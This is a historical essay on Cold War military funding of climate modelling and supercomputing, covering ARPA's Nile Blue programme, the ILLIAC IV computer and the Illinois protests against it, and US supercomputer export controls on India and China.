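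Harper's account of the unit's early problems is mostly about administration. The three services had to find a computer, a building, staff and money, and work together despite their different institutional cultures. They also had to deal with a federal bureaucracy that did not always understand what they needed. The unit's first models also performed badly, although they represented several layers of the atmosphere and should have improved on the ENIAC model. Forecasters went back to a single-layer model, which gave them useful guidance for almost a decade.

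The services eventually set up separate centres. Thormeyer, Clancy and Clarke (2004), writing from inside the Navy's centre in *The evolution of Fleet Numerical Meteorology and Oceanography Center*, attribute this mainly to "differing customer requirements". The Navy's customers are ships, so its centre became an early leader in forecasting ocean waves and later specialised in models that link the air and the sea. It also runs its supercomputers in a classified environment and sends out its forecasts over secure channels, an arrangement that would not suit an agency that has to warn the public about storms. The Air Force wanted forecasts for anywhere in the world it might fight, as its later choice of GALWEM showed.

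Nobody seems to have objected in principle to civilians and officers sharing a model. The separate centres had common scientific origins, and by 2004 all three were cooperating again, on projects including the WRF model, because none had money to spare. Military forecasters faced no barrier to using this science, since their services had paid for it and helped run it from the beginning.

### Why the Pentagon wanted a climate model

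The military use of a climate model is less obvious than that of a weather model. A bomber crew needs to know about tomorrow's clouds and has little use for a region's average rainfall under altered conditions. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) nevertheless started a climate programme, code-named Nile Blue, because it worried about what the Soviet Union might do to the Arctic.

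Soviet engineers had an old scheme to divert Siberian rivers from the Arctic Ocean south to dry farmland. With less fresh water, the ocean's surface would become saltier, and much of the winter ice might not form. Another proposal, from about 1956, was to dam the Bering Strait and pump Arctic water into the Pacific, which would draw warm Atlantic water north. A third was to spread soot on the ice so it would absorb more sunlight and melt. Open water is darker than ice and absorbs more of the sun's heat, so some scientists suspected the ice would not come back once it was gone. Mikhail Budyko, the leading Soviet climate expert, advised against such projects because nobody could predict their effects.

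Nile Blue aimed to make that prediction. According to the preface to *Analysis of the Mean Forcing Fields* (Gates, 1972), a technical report from the programme, the United States needed to be able to evaluate the consequences of any action that might modify the climate, detect trends in the global circulation that came before a change, whether natural or artificial, and find ways to counter any harmful changes. The preface adds that these abilities would "tend to deter malicious manipulation", presumably because a rival could not hope to act unnoticed.

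R. R. Rapp worked on the programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California with close ties to the military. In a conference talk, *Climate Modification and National Security*, Rapp (1970) called a deliberate attack on the US climate possible but not very likely. He was more concerned that somebody would try to improve a bad situation elsewhere and accidentally damage the US climate.

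The budget was large for the field. Ridgeway reported at the time, in *Now its geophysical warfare*, that ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, gave Congress figures of $2 million for fiscal year 1971 and $3 million for 1973. Lukasik attributed the spending to heavier use of computers and to running and evaluating the experiments. Another $400,000 went to research on past climates because an agency official argued that checking a climate model required knowing how the climate had behaved before.

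### The model that RAND ran

Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa had built the programme's central model at the University of California, Los Angeles, rather than at RAND, and civilian scientists thought well of it. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* records that Charney wanted it to be the first model tested for an international research programme on how far ahead weather could be forecast.

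RAND's work with the model was also civilian at first, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. Around 1970, as opponents of the Vietnam War attacked anything that looked military, the foundation stopped funding work with open military connections, and the RAND group turned to ARPA for money. The journalist Sharon Weinberger, who interviewed several of the people involved, likewise reports that ARPA rescued the work when the foundation was about to cancel it. The foundation's withdrawal presumably kept its grants clear of controversy, but it also moved a civilian climate model onto a military budget while the same people continued to work on it.

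The model divided the globe into a grid of 4 degrees of latitude by 5 of longitude, which gives more than 3,000 points. At each point it tracked wind and temperature at two levels of the lower atmosphere and moisture at the lower level only. It moved forward in short steps, as the ENIAC model did, but it also included the sources of the atmosphere's energy and moisture. Its equation for moisture shows the pattern:

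$$\frac{\partial(\pi q)}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot(\pi q\,\mathbf{V}) - \frac{\partial(\pi q\,\dot\sigma)}{\partial\sigma} + \pi Q$$

$q$ is the moisture in each kilogram of air, and $\pi$ is the difference in pressure between the ground and the top of the model, which measures how much air the column contains. The first term on the right is the moisture that the wind $\mathbf{V}$ carries in or out sideways. The second is the moisture carried up or down. $\sigma$ is the vertical position, and $\dot\sigma$ is the speed of vertical motion. $Q$ is evaporation minus rain and snow. The equations for wind and temperature work the same way, with friction and heating in place of $Q$.

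The model calculated evaporation, rain and heating as it ran, but its users fixed the sea surface temperature and the position of the sea ice in advance. This made experiments easy to set up. Rapp explained that a programmer could change the model's version of the earth's surface by inserting a few statements into the program, then run it to see the effect on the winds.

The fixed ocean temperature was also a serious limitation. Because the ocean could not warm up or freeze over, the model on its own could not show whether the Arctic ice would return after somebody removed it. The Soviet schemes were alarming because the ice might not return. Rapp acknowledged that the passive ocean was one of the model's big deficiencies, and RAND was working on ocean models that it hoped to join to the atmospheric model.

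### Taking the ice off the Arctic Ocean

RAND's first experiment was to run the model with the Arctic ice and again without it. Comparing the two runs would not have been enough to show the effect of removing the ice. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had argued that two simulations that differ by only a tiny error at the start will, after a limited time, differ as much as two states picked at random. Any two runs that started even slightly differently would therefore disagree eventually, even if both included the ice.

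The group dealt with this by repeating the runs with small random errors in the starting temperatures. If the average circulation without ice differed from the average with ice by more than the random errors could explain, the ice was probably responsible. Preliminary results indicated that it was, since the average circulation between 30 and 60 days after the ice was removed was significantly different. Rapp cautioned that his group had not yet worked out what this meant for the climate, and that a model that reproduces today's climate may still be wrong about an altered one.

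In other experiments the group removed the cold surface water of the eastern tropical Pacific and reduced part of the incoming sunlight by 10%. Rapp also wanted to know what would happen if somebody created lakes in deserts, diverted ocean currents, or covered large areas of sea with a film that slowed evaporation. RAND's nine subprojects in 1970 dealt with how models behaved, the physics in them, or the record of past climates, and none dealt with how to carry out an attack.

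Computing time limited this work. Simulating one day took 26 minutes on a large IBM machine, so simulating ten years would have taken more than two months of continuous running. Pass (1974) reports in *User's Guide to Auxiliary Programs for the Mintz-Arakawa Atmospheric Model* that a 60-day simulation took 25 hours and produced two billion numbers, of which the project stored 15 million. Rapp pointed out that climate is an average over years, but the group's runs covered only a month or two. The group hoped to make longer runs on ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer that ARPA was also funding.

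The model performed worst in some of the regions that mattered most to the Pentagon. Gates (1974), in *The Simulation of Arctic Climate with a Global General Circulation Model*, found that the simulated Arctic generally resembled the real one, but its January air was too warm and it had far too little cloud. Both errors affect how much heat the surface gains and loses, and therefore how far anyone could trust an experiment on Arctic ice. Ruth Reck, an atmospheric scientist at General Motors, told the modellers at a conference that they were starting to confuse their models with reality. Decades later she told Weinberger that she stood by this, although she thought the research had clearly shown that climate change was real.

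### Whether "a U.S. capability" meant a weapon

John Perry, an Air Force meteorologist, took over Nile Blue, then a classified programme, in 1971. He told Weinberger that one of his first decisions was to end the secrecy. Worries about Soviet nuclear tests could stay secret, but climate modelling did not need to, and a classified programme would have had trouble recruiting academics during the Vietnam War. The secrecy had also encouraged rumours that ARPA was trying to alter the weather. An official from the State Department's arms control office once came with top-secret clearances to find out what the programme was hiding, and Perry remembered him as "very disappointed" to find nothing.

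Lukasik's statement to Congress sounds more aggressive. He said that major powers could modify the climate in ways that might seriously harm American security, and that Nile Blue existed "to achieve a U.S. capability". Ridgeway's article cuts the quotation off there and presents the programme, together with the Operation Popeye rainmaking campaign in Laos, as part of a growing Pentagon interest in "geophysical warfare". In a 1973 paper later republished by Science for the People, the meteorologist and anti-war activist Peter Caplan called the programme the most important work on climate modification. It had been renamed Climate Dynamics by then, but this did not reassure Caplan, who saw climate modification as a route to new environmental weapons.

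The missing half of the sentence was probably harmless. Gates's preface also uses the word "capability", there referring to evaluating, detecting and countering climate changes, and the same three aims appear in the Senate hearings. Lukasik also had a reason to stress security, since the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required defence research to be directly related to a military function. In a secret 1974 study, which had no need to reassure the public, the Department of Defense listed Nile Blue's successor only as a computer programme. The study concluded that climate modification had limited military use, because nobody could predict the size of the effect and the operation would probably be obvious.

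All this supports Perry's account that the programme was not developing a weapon. But the critics were right that its results could have helped an attacker. A model good enough to predict what would happen to American farms if the Soviet Union melted the Arctic ice could also predict what would happen to Soviet farms if the United States did something similar. Even a way to counter a harmful change might be a form of climate modification. Nile Blue stayed harmless partly because of the intentions of the people running it and partly because the model was crude. The 1974 Department of Defense study mentions a May 1972 rule requiring the president's specific approval for climate modification operations, but the rule was part of a civilian policy, and the government had put off deciding on military uses.

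Computing may have mattered as much as the Soviet threat in ARPA's decision to fund climate modelling. The agency needed projects to justify the expense of ILLIAC IV, and Perry recalled that climate modelling was "a very good customer for computer science". The American Institute of Physics history treats the Soviet schemes as a plausible rationale for money the agency was already looking for ways to spend.

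### When the programme began

Weinberger traces Nile Blue to 23 March 1971, when the Soviet Union set off three underground nuclear explosions, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, to test whether such blasts could dig a canal between two rivers. The full plan called for hundreds of explosions. Lukasik, who was 87 when Weinberger interviewed him, remembered being alarmed by the intelligence briefing and deciding that his agency needed a climate programme.

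According to documents from the time, Nile Blue began well before the blasts. Lukasik himself told Congress that the agency had established it in fiscal year 1970, which began in July 1969. Rapp said in September 1970 that RAND's part had been running for about a year. RAND (1977), in a review of the project's output, dates it from 1969 to 1975. These sources agree, and two date from within a few years of the events, so the project almost certainly began in 1969.

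The memories probably have some basis in fact, though. Perry arrived in the year of the blasts, and the budget grew soon afterwards. The explosions may well have made the director care about what had been a modest study, and people would naturally remember that as the beginning. Perry's story about secrecy also needs qualifying, because Rapp had already described RAND's models and their connection to national security at a meteorological conference in 1970. At least part of the research was therefore public before Perry arrived.

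### The return to civilian funding

ARPA pays for research for a fixed term, and it ended its climate programme in 1976. The National Science Foundation and NOAA continued the work, which eventually led to a national climate programme. The RAND model moved to Oregon State University, where scientists used it to study global warming. The National Science Foundation, which had withdrawn its support for the model around 1970, funded it again there.

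Several things made this easy, the first being that RAND had published the model. In 1970 Rapp's programmers were still waiting for good documentation before they could adapt the code to a new machine. *A Documentation of the Mintz-Arakawa Two-Level Atmospheric General Circulation Model* (Gates, Batten and colleagues, 1971) printed the complete program and described every constant in it. Any university with a large enough computer could then run the model without asking the Pentagon. The military had never owned the model exclusively, and in his 1972 report Gates thanked Mintz and Arakawa for permission to use it.

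Researchers could also continue the work outside ARPA. Perry did so at the National Science Foundation. Academics who had joined because of ARPA's money stayed in the field after it ran out, and one of them, Warren Wiscombe, credits the agency with turning him from an applied mathematician into a climate scientist. He recalled that the sciences that later made up climate research had "brick walls between them" before the programme brought them together. If Perry had kept the programme classified, fewer of these people would have joined, and those who did would have found it harder to take their results with them.

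The Pentagon also had little reason to keep the research, which had produced nothing of obvious military value, and the Soviet Union eventually abandoned its plan to redirect the rivers. Meanwhile, civilian demand was growing. In December 1972 two geologists, George Kukla and R. K. Matthews, wrote to President Nixon to warn that the climate might be cooling dangerously. They were wrong about the direction, but Nixon ordered an interagency panel to investigate, and it recommended a government climate programme. By the time ARPA's money ended, civilian agencies were ready to pay for the research.

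## The ILLIAC IV supercomputer and the University of Illinois, 1966–1982

ILLIAC IV, the supercomputer that ARPA's climate modellers hoped to use, began as a University of Illinois project designed by Daniel Slotnick, a professor there. The university put up a building for it in Urbana, but after the student protests of 1970, ARPA installed it at NASA's Ames Research Center in California instead. A secret Defense Department experiment took up almost all of the machine's first working year.

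### One instruction, 64 processors

An ordinary computer of the 1960s did one calculation at a time. In ILLIAC IV, a single control unit sent each instruction to 64 processors at once, and each processor carried it out on the numbers in its own small memory. Hord (1982), in *The Illiac IV*, compares the processors to 64 mathematicians working out price-earnings ratios. Together they can find the average ratio for the whole New York Stock Exchange much faster than one mathematician can, because each can take different companies, but they can't work out a single company's ratio any faster.

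A program could switch off individual processors, for example when some had finished a repeated calculation and others had not. Each processor connected directly to only four others: its two immediate neighbours and the two eight places away. Moving a number from processor 9 to processor 18 therefore took two steps.

This design suits physics on a grid, where the same equations apply at every point and each point is affected most by those near it. Weather, airflow over a wing and the shock wave from an explosion can all be modelled this way, so the machine was useful for both civilian and military work.

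Slotnick had wanted 256 processors and a billion operations a second. Texas Instruments could not make the dense circuits the design needed, and switching to simpler ones probably delayed the project by about two years. As costs rose, the team cut the machine to 64 processors. It eventually ran at up to 300 million instructions a second on suitable problems. The estimated cost was about $8 million when the university's trustees signed the contract in February 1966, over $24 million by January 1970, and $31 million by April 1972.

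### The Pentagon's money and the university's share

ARPA paid for the ILLIAC IV project through the Air Force, with the University of Illinois as prime contractor. *History of Parallel Processing at Burroughs* (Stokes, 1981) describes a plan in which the university would write the system software and subcontract the hardware. The Burroughs Corporation assembled the machine in Paoli, Pennsylvania.

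Military uses were part of the plan from the start. Gilliam's history of ARPA's management of the project lists anti-submarine warfare, ballistic missile defence and climate dynamics among the intended applications. ARPA also thought such a machine could calculate the effects of nuclear weapons. The university expected to run the machine and to get about a third of the operating time for its own research.

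The arrangement was familiar to Illinois. The Army and the university had jointly funded two computers in 1949, according to *History*, a timeline from the university's Siebel School of computing. One stayed in Urbana as the first ILLIAC, and the other went to the Army's laboratory in Aberdeen, where ENIAC had made its weather forecasts. In 1966 Illinois had no equivalent of the civil clauses that some German universities later adopted to commit themselves to civilian research.

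### The Mansfield Amendment

The terms of such partnerships changed on 19 November 1969, when President Nixon signed that year's military procurement act, *Public Law 91-121* (1969). Section 203 barred the Pentagon from spending the act's funds on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision is named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, though The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) credited it to Senator Fulbright.

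Until then, a scientist with a defence grant could often describe the work as pure research. Now the Pentagon had to be able to identify the specific military purpose it served. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly promised to support only work whose military connection was "clearly documented". In February 1970 Physics Today reported that campus researchers worried that if they called their work militarily relevant to keep their grants, they might have to defend it to militant students. Other researchers welcomed the prospect of less military influence on academic science.

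The strict test lasted less than a year. In October 1970, Congress passed *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation" and left the judgement to the Secretary of Defense. That passage covered research that contractors did on their own account, but the U.S. Code (2011) contains the same test for any research the department finances. Almost any science has a potential military use, so this test would rarely have stopped a secretary who wanted to fund a project.

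The amendment had some effect on research funding. The Crimson had predicted that it could end most defence grants at Harvard but probably would not. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the Pentagon had disqualified some projects and had not decided what to do with their equipment. According to Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, military work for a time either left the universities or became more openly military.

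The amendment was an odd barrier because it restricted civilian science on a military budget but did not restrict military use of a university's work. A computer meant for missile defence and submarine hunting could easily pass the 1969 test. If anything, the amendment gave ARPA a reason to emphasise those uses just as students were looking for evidence of them.

### The newspaper story and the protests

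On 6 January 1970, seven weeks after Nixon signed the act, the student newspaper, *The Daily Illini*, ran the headline "Department of Defense to employ UI computer for nuclear weaponry". According to *Flash Point* (Metz, 2020), a history by a former student protester, the story reported that the Defense Department would use about two-thirds of the machine's operating time and that the machine would play a vital role in developing more sophisticated nuclear weapons.

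The story was right about the money and apparently about the two-thirds share, which the university's archivists still cite. The headline was misleading because it presented one possible use as the machine's purpose. ARPA was interested in weapons effects, but calculating what a bomb does is different from designing one. Hord's survey of the machine's later applications describes no weapons design. It does include programs for shock pressure and radiation transport, which a weapons laboratory could have used, and some users were anonymous, so nobody can rule out weapons design completely.

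Later retellings introduced another error. Thelen's *ILLIAC IV* reproduces a 1998 article from the same newspaper saying that the Defense Department had planned to put the computer on campus in return for military access. This account leaves out Slotnick, who designed the machine and negotiated its contract.

Faculty for University Reform quickly issued demands, and a day later the Radical Union, a student group, called for the immediate cancellation of ILLIAC IV. The riots of early March were about a recruiting visit by General Electric, not ILLIAC IV. In May, after American troops entered Cambodia and National Guardsmen killed four people at Kent State University, students voted to strike and again demanded the project's cancellation. By then, ILLIAC was one grievance among many. One student complained in a letter to the newspaper that adding it to the strike would confuse people who were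 protesting over Cambodia and Kent State.

Around this time the machine's opponents stopped objecting to its presence on campus and concentrated on blocking particular military uses. On 9 May, which they called a day of "Illiaction", thousands attended a rally and many then marched toward the building site. They stopped at an intersection, which the police cleared, and never reached the site. The computer was still with Burroughs in Pennsylvania.

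Chancellor Jack Peltason held a teach-in about the computer, and work on the building continued despite the opposition. That May, Peltason and the university's president, David Henry, publicly called for an early end to the war, but neither cancelled the project. Slotnick was also having trouble with colleagues who disliked an academic department running a project that cost a million dollars a month, and the university moved it into a separate centre.

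Slotnick reportedly feared that radicals would attack the machine. The evidence is thin, because *The People of ILLIAC IV*, by michalbrennek, takes the claim from Wikipedia. But the fear would have been reasonable after 24 August 1970, when a truck bomb aimed at an Army mathematics centre at the University of Wisconsin killed the physicist Robert Fassnacht.

### Decision, delivery and first useful work

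ARPA decided in January 1971 to send the machine to Ames. michalbrennek recounts that Hans Mark, the director of Ames, had heard from the physicist Edward Teller that the machine was available. Mark's negotiators promised to make it work and use it to simulate airflow. Ames was also on a Navy airfield, where the machine would be much easier to guard.

Published accounts disagree about what happened when, mostly because they count different events as the machine's arrival or its start:

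| Event | Most likely date | Other dates given |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA chooses Ames | January 1971 | |
| Burroughs delivers the machine | April 1972 | 1971 |
| First successful runs | 1973 | |
| Regular, reliable service begins | November 1975 | 1974 |
| NASA switches it off | September 1981 | 1982 |

Hord's book gives both 1971 and spring 1972 for the machine's delivery. The earlier date is probably that of the decision. The Siebel School's timeline lists the machine as operational in 1974, but Hord reports that engineers were still finding thousands of manufacturing faults in the summer of 1975. NASA turned the machine off in 1981 and decommissioned it a year later, according to The Chip Letter's *ILLIAC IV Supercomputer*.

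### What the machine did at Ames

For its first few years in California the machine was so unreliable that some programmers split it into three groups of 21 processors and ran the same problem on each. If two groups agreed, the program accepted their answer and continued. Otherwise it went back and tried again.

Two attempts to run atmospheric models on the ILLIAC IV failed. One was a climate model from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, which michalbrennek describes as a descendant of the Mintz-Arakawa model that RAND had used. It ran to the end but produced physically impossible negative air pressures. In Hord's words, it "didn't make weather". The other was the Navy's forecasting model. Its programmers gave up after relying on a compiler that wasn't fully debugged. The Navy already had both the model and access to the computer, so its barrier was purely technical.

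From November 1975 to October 1976 the machine worked almost exclusively on the Fixed/Mobile Experiment, a project of ARPA's Tactical Technology Office, and other users got the remaining time. The Defense Department classified the project as Secret, so Ames had to secure the computer and set up an encrypted link to a remote site. Hord says that the project succeeded but doesn't say what it was for.

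An October 1976 article, which Hord reprints, describes the workload differently. It attributes about 20% of operating time to airflow research by NASA, which housed the computer, and the other 80% to a "diverse, and often anonymous, group of users". michalbrennek takes the 80% to be mainly classified work on seismic and other signals, but that is not in the article.

The work became more varied after the experiment ended. In 1978 dozens of projects were under way for many federal agencies:

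- Ames researchers simulated aircraft buffeting and the flow of air around the Space Shuttle.
- The Naval Surface Weapons Center paid for a program that processed satellite tracking data.
- ARPA's nuclear monitoring office was the main supporter of earthquake simulations, which could help distinguish earthquakes from underground nuclear tests.
- Other agencies used satellite images to map crops, forests and land use.

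Some of this is hard to classify. The earthquake program served a test ban treaty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to use the same program to assess earthquake risk at a power station.

### Whether the protests changed the work

The University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois* says the protests led to the machine's removal. The protests almost certainly contributed, but ARPA had other reasons. Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, later said that university people were "unwilling to look at some kinds of problems; maybe the classified ones". He also doubted that a university should manage a large computing operation, and after years of delays and rising costs, many people in industry had come to agree.

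After the move, the Defense Department got nearly all of the computer's time in the first year at Ames, although the original plan had given it two-thirds. An experiment that required securing the whole computer would have been difficult on a campus where thousands had rallied against the machine. It might have been possible by late 1975, because the war was over and the violent protests at Illinois had ended years before. But ARPA had more freedom to do secret work at Ames, and Roberts's explanation suggests that it had expected this.

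The university's reluctance was therefore a barrier only to using the machine in Urbana, because ARPA had paid for the computer and could send it elsewhere. The protesters got the computer off the campus, though they had stopped asking for that by May 1970, but they did not get the limits on its use that they had come to want. Once the machine was in California, the university no longer had any control over who used it.

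By moving the machine, ARPA lost the use of the operating system that Illinois had written. Ames replaced the Burroughs computer meant to connect ILLIAC IV to its users, and the change required new system software. The university lost its role as operator and its guaranteed third of the computing time, though michalbrennek reports that its researchers continued to develop programs for the machine through the 1970s.

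ILLIAC IV eventually became a civilian computer, for reasons unrelated to the protests. In June 1979 ARPA decided that the machine had proved its usefulness and no longer needed ARPA's sponsorship. NASA took full control and stopped accepting new projects from other agencies. In its last two years, the machine mainly simulated wind tunnels.

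## Export controls on scientific supercomputers in India and China

ARPA could move ILLIAC IV out of a university because ARPA owned it. A government gives up that power when it lets a company sell a supercomputer abroad, so it has to set conditions before the machine ships. It does this through export controls, which require official permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. Since the 1980s, the United States has used these controls to try to keep other countries from using scientific computers for weapons work, with mixed results in India and China.

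### Why a forecasting computer can also simulate a bomb

John von Neumann saw in the 1940s that weather and nuclear explosions are both problems of fluid motion. So is the airflow around a missile, and the metal in an exploding warhead also flows like a liquid under enough pressure. Programs for all of them track how mass, momentum and energy move across a grid. Weather programs add moisture, sunlight and the Earth's rotation and advance in steps of minutes, while warhead programs add nuclear reactions and the behaviour of metals under extreme pressure and advance in steps of less than a millionth of a second. These differences are all in the software, which the computer's buyer can write.

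Missile designers need supercomputers mainly because they have to try so many variants. Iain Boyd, an aerospace engineer, told the Washington Post that designing a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, requires analyzing hundreds to thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. He said this could take a decade without supercomputers (reprinted by the University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). A first nuclear bomb does not require a supercomputer, and India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without one. Supercomputers are more useful for making warheads smaller or checking old ones without test explosions.

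A seller cannot easily tell which of these jobs a computer is doing. An inspector can confirm that the machine is still in the building, but not what it has been used to calculate. Its logs record who ran a program and for how long, but the owner can label a warhead simulation as an ocean study. To be certain of a program's purpose, somebody would have to read and understand it. In the 1990s American engineers were developing sealed recorders, like those on aircraft, and an operating system that would run only approved programs, but nobody had shown that a determined owner could not get around them.

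Buyers' stated purposes are also unreliable. Russia's atomic energy ministry once said it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modelling. Its minister, Victor Mikhaylov, later admitted in a letter to the US energy secretary that the computers would help "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear weapons, according to *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

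### The Cray that India bought for the monsoon

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy at least two American supercomputers to forecast the summer monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, over half of the forecast period.

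American officials worried that India would use the computer for nuclear weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. Negotiators were deadlocked for a year over safeguards. Washington wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. By the end of 1986 the Americans had reportedly dropped both demands.

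India wanted the X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer from the American company Cray Research, but in October 1987 the United States agreed to sell it only the single-processor X-MP/14. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million and called the deal the first American sale of such an advanced computer to a non-Western country. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had accepted the smaller model in a letter to President Ronald Reagan, writing, "We hope it will be upgraded quickly" (National Security Archive, 1987).

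The restriction on size was milder than it sounds. That November, K. Natwar Singh, a junior foreign minister, told parliament that the two models contained the same technology and identical processors (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). If so, a weapons calculation that could use both of the larger model's processors would take at most about twice as long on the smaller one.

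Access was much more tightly restricted. Jagdish Shukla, an Indian-born NASA scientist who set up the machine at India's centre for medium-range weather forecasting, recalled high fences and layers of guards with rifles. Only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room, and Shukla was the only person of Indian origin among them, according to ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*. He was speaking decades later, but Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* reported in the 1990s that the computer had been under direct American security until 1994. In practice, India seems to have accepted terms close to those it had rejected in 1986.

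The safeguards stopped at least one attempt at military use. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that scientists had tried to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" for a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. The Indian press called this "American highhandedness", while Cray cited it as proof that the safeguards worked. The incident also justified Washington's original suspicion that Indian weapons engineers would want to use the computer.

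### PARAM, and whether the control delayed India

Cray built a second machine around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a 1993 Washington Post article by Stuart Auerbach about what happened to it. The administration of President George H. W. Bush argued for two years about how to prevent the computer's use in weapons work, and India gave up in December 1992. By then the technology was 11 years old and nobody else wanted the machine. The $10 million computer stayed on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray used its insides to test spare parts.

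Meanwhile, India had built its own supercomputer, PARAM, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. According to Auerbach, the government spent $10 million on the project because it was tired of licensing battles. A PARAM cost about $350,000, and the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. PARAM's 14 buyers included two research institutes in Russia. The machines had no American guards, and India was free to use them for nuclear work.

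PARAM was already on sale in 1991, so the collapse of the second Cray deal cannot have prompted its development. The refusal of the larger model in 1987 is a likelier cause, since India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which built PARAM, the following year. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former senior Indian official, remembered the reverse order, telling ThePrint's audience that India's own project had helped overcome American reluctance. His account doesn't fit the 1987 agreement, though the project may explain why Washington later became more relaxed.

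Cray's Lisa Kjaer complained that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, thought the policy had been vindicated because it had forced India to develop its own machine, PARAM. His argument depends on PARAM being a poor substitute for a Cray, and there is some evidence that it was. When engineers moved the weather centre's forecasting program onto PARAM, it "did not give exact results" and its performance was unstable, according to Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the transfer. Bhasin had since joined Cray's parent company, and PARAM's chief, V. P. Bhatkar, disputed his account.

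Better evidence comes from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which does India's nuclear weapons research. It had built its own computers because the Americans would not let it use a Cray. Yet by 1996 the head of its computer division, H. K. Kaura, was hoping to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs, because the centre's own machines would need modification to do them. The centre is unlikely to have wanted to return to a supplier that had refused it for a decade if its own machines had been a satisfactory replacement.

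The control therefore probably slowed some Indian weapons calculations, perhaps by several years, but it did not stop India from testing nuclear devices in May 1998. After the tests, US law barred sales to India of any goods and technology that the Commerce Department controlled, as the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* noted. The refusals encouraged India to build PARAM, but they were not the only reason it could, because cheap processors were making such machines possible everywhere. A Stanford study from the late 1990s, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, argued that controls can work only if the computers have features that allow effective control. In April 1998 scientists at Los Alamos built a machine from 70 commercial processors in four days for about $150,000. Its speed was more than five times the limit above which every computer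 sale to India or China needed a licence.

The United States had already relaxed its limits several times, and it did not apply them equally. For instance, it approved Cray and IBM supercomputers for Israel, although they could have helped a bomb programme that the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* called "well-known but officially secret".

### The Tianhe computers and the Entity List

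China posed a different problem because it was building its own supercomputers from American chips. The US government had no sale of a finished machine to block, and the chips were the same ones that companies put in ordinary servers. The government therefore restricted particular buyers through the Entity List, a public list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

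On 18 February 2015 the committee added China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. NUDT had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers at these centres. Tianhe-2 was then the fastest in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published the notice, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). Its only evidence is the one-sentence claim that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

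The public can check little of this, because the committee did not publish the specific facts that the legal standard, "reasonable cause to believe", requires. The committee uses classified information when it considers removing a name, and presumably used it here too. The suspicion was plausible, since NUDT has always been a military university. Its scientists also do civilian-looking research, and later produced XiHe, an AI model of the ocean. The Tianhe machines therefore had military origins, although civilian researchers could use them.

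Under the notice, officials would review licence applications case by case, a more lenient policy than the presumption of denial for the other organisations added that day. This made little difference to Intel, which had supplied chips for Chinese supercomputers for years. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reported in April 2015 that the government had refused the company's licence application. By June 2018 NUDT had upgraded Tianhe-2 anyway, using accelerator chips of its own design, and nearly doubled its speed. As in India, the control delayed the buyer somewhat and gave it a reason to stop relying on American suppliers.

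The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) revealed that NUDT had also evaded the controls by continuing to buy American items under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list. The same notice said that Sugon, another Chinese supercomputer maker, had publicly acknowledged a variety of military users, which was stronger public evidence than anything in the 2015 notice.

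On 8 April 2021 the committee added four more national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, including Phytium. This time it applied a presumption of denial. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave an even more general explanation. It accused all seven of supporting China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, without saying which had done what.

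### What was public about the hypersonic simulations

The evidence on hypersonic missiles is better, and some of it came from Chinese scientists. In 2015 Ye Youda, a researcher at the state aerodynamics laboratory in Mianyang and a key scientist on the hypersonic weapon project, complained in the Chinese Science Bulletin about a shortage of computing power. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* reported that the project's computer had about a tenth of the speed of NASA's Pleiades. China had much faster machines, but Ye said that moving the work to one like Tianhe-2, the country's most famous supercomputer, would require new algorithms and software. So China's hypersonic designers were apparently not using Tianhe-2 in 2015, partly for technical reasons.

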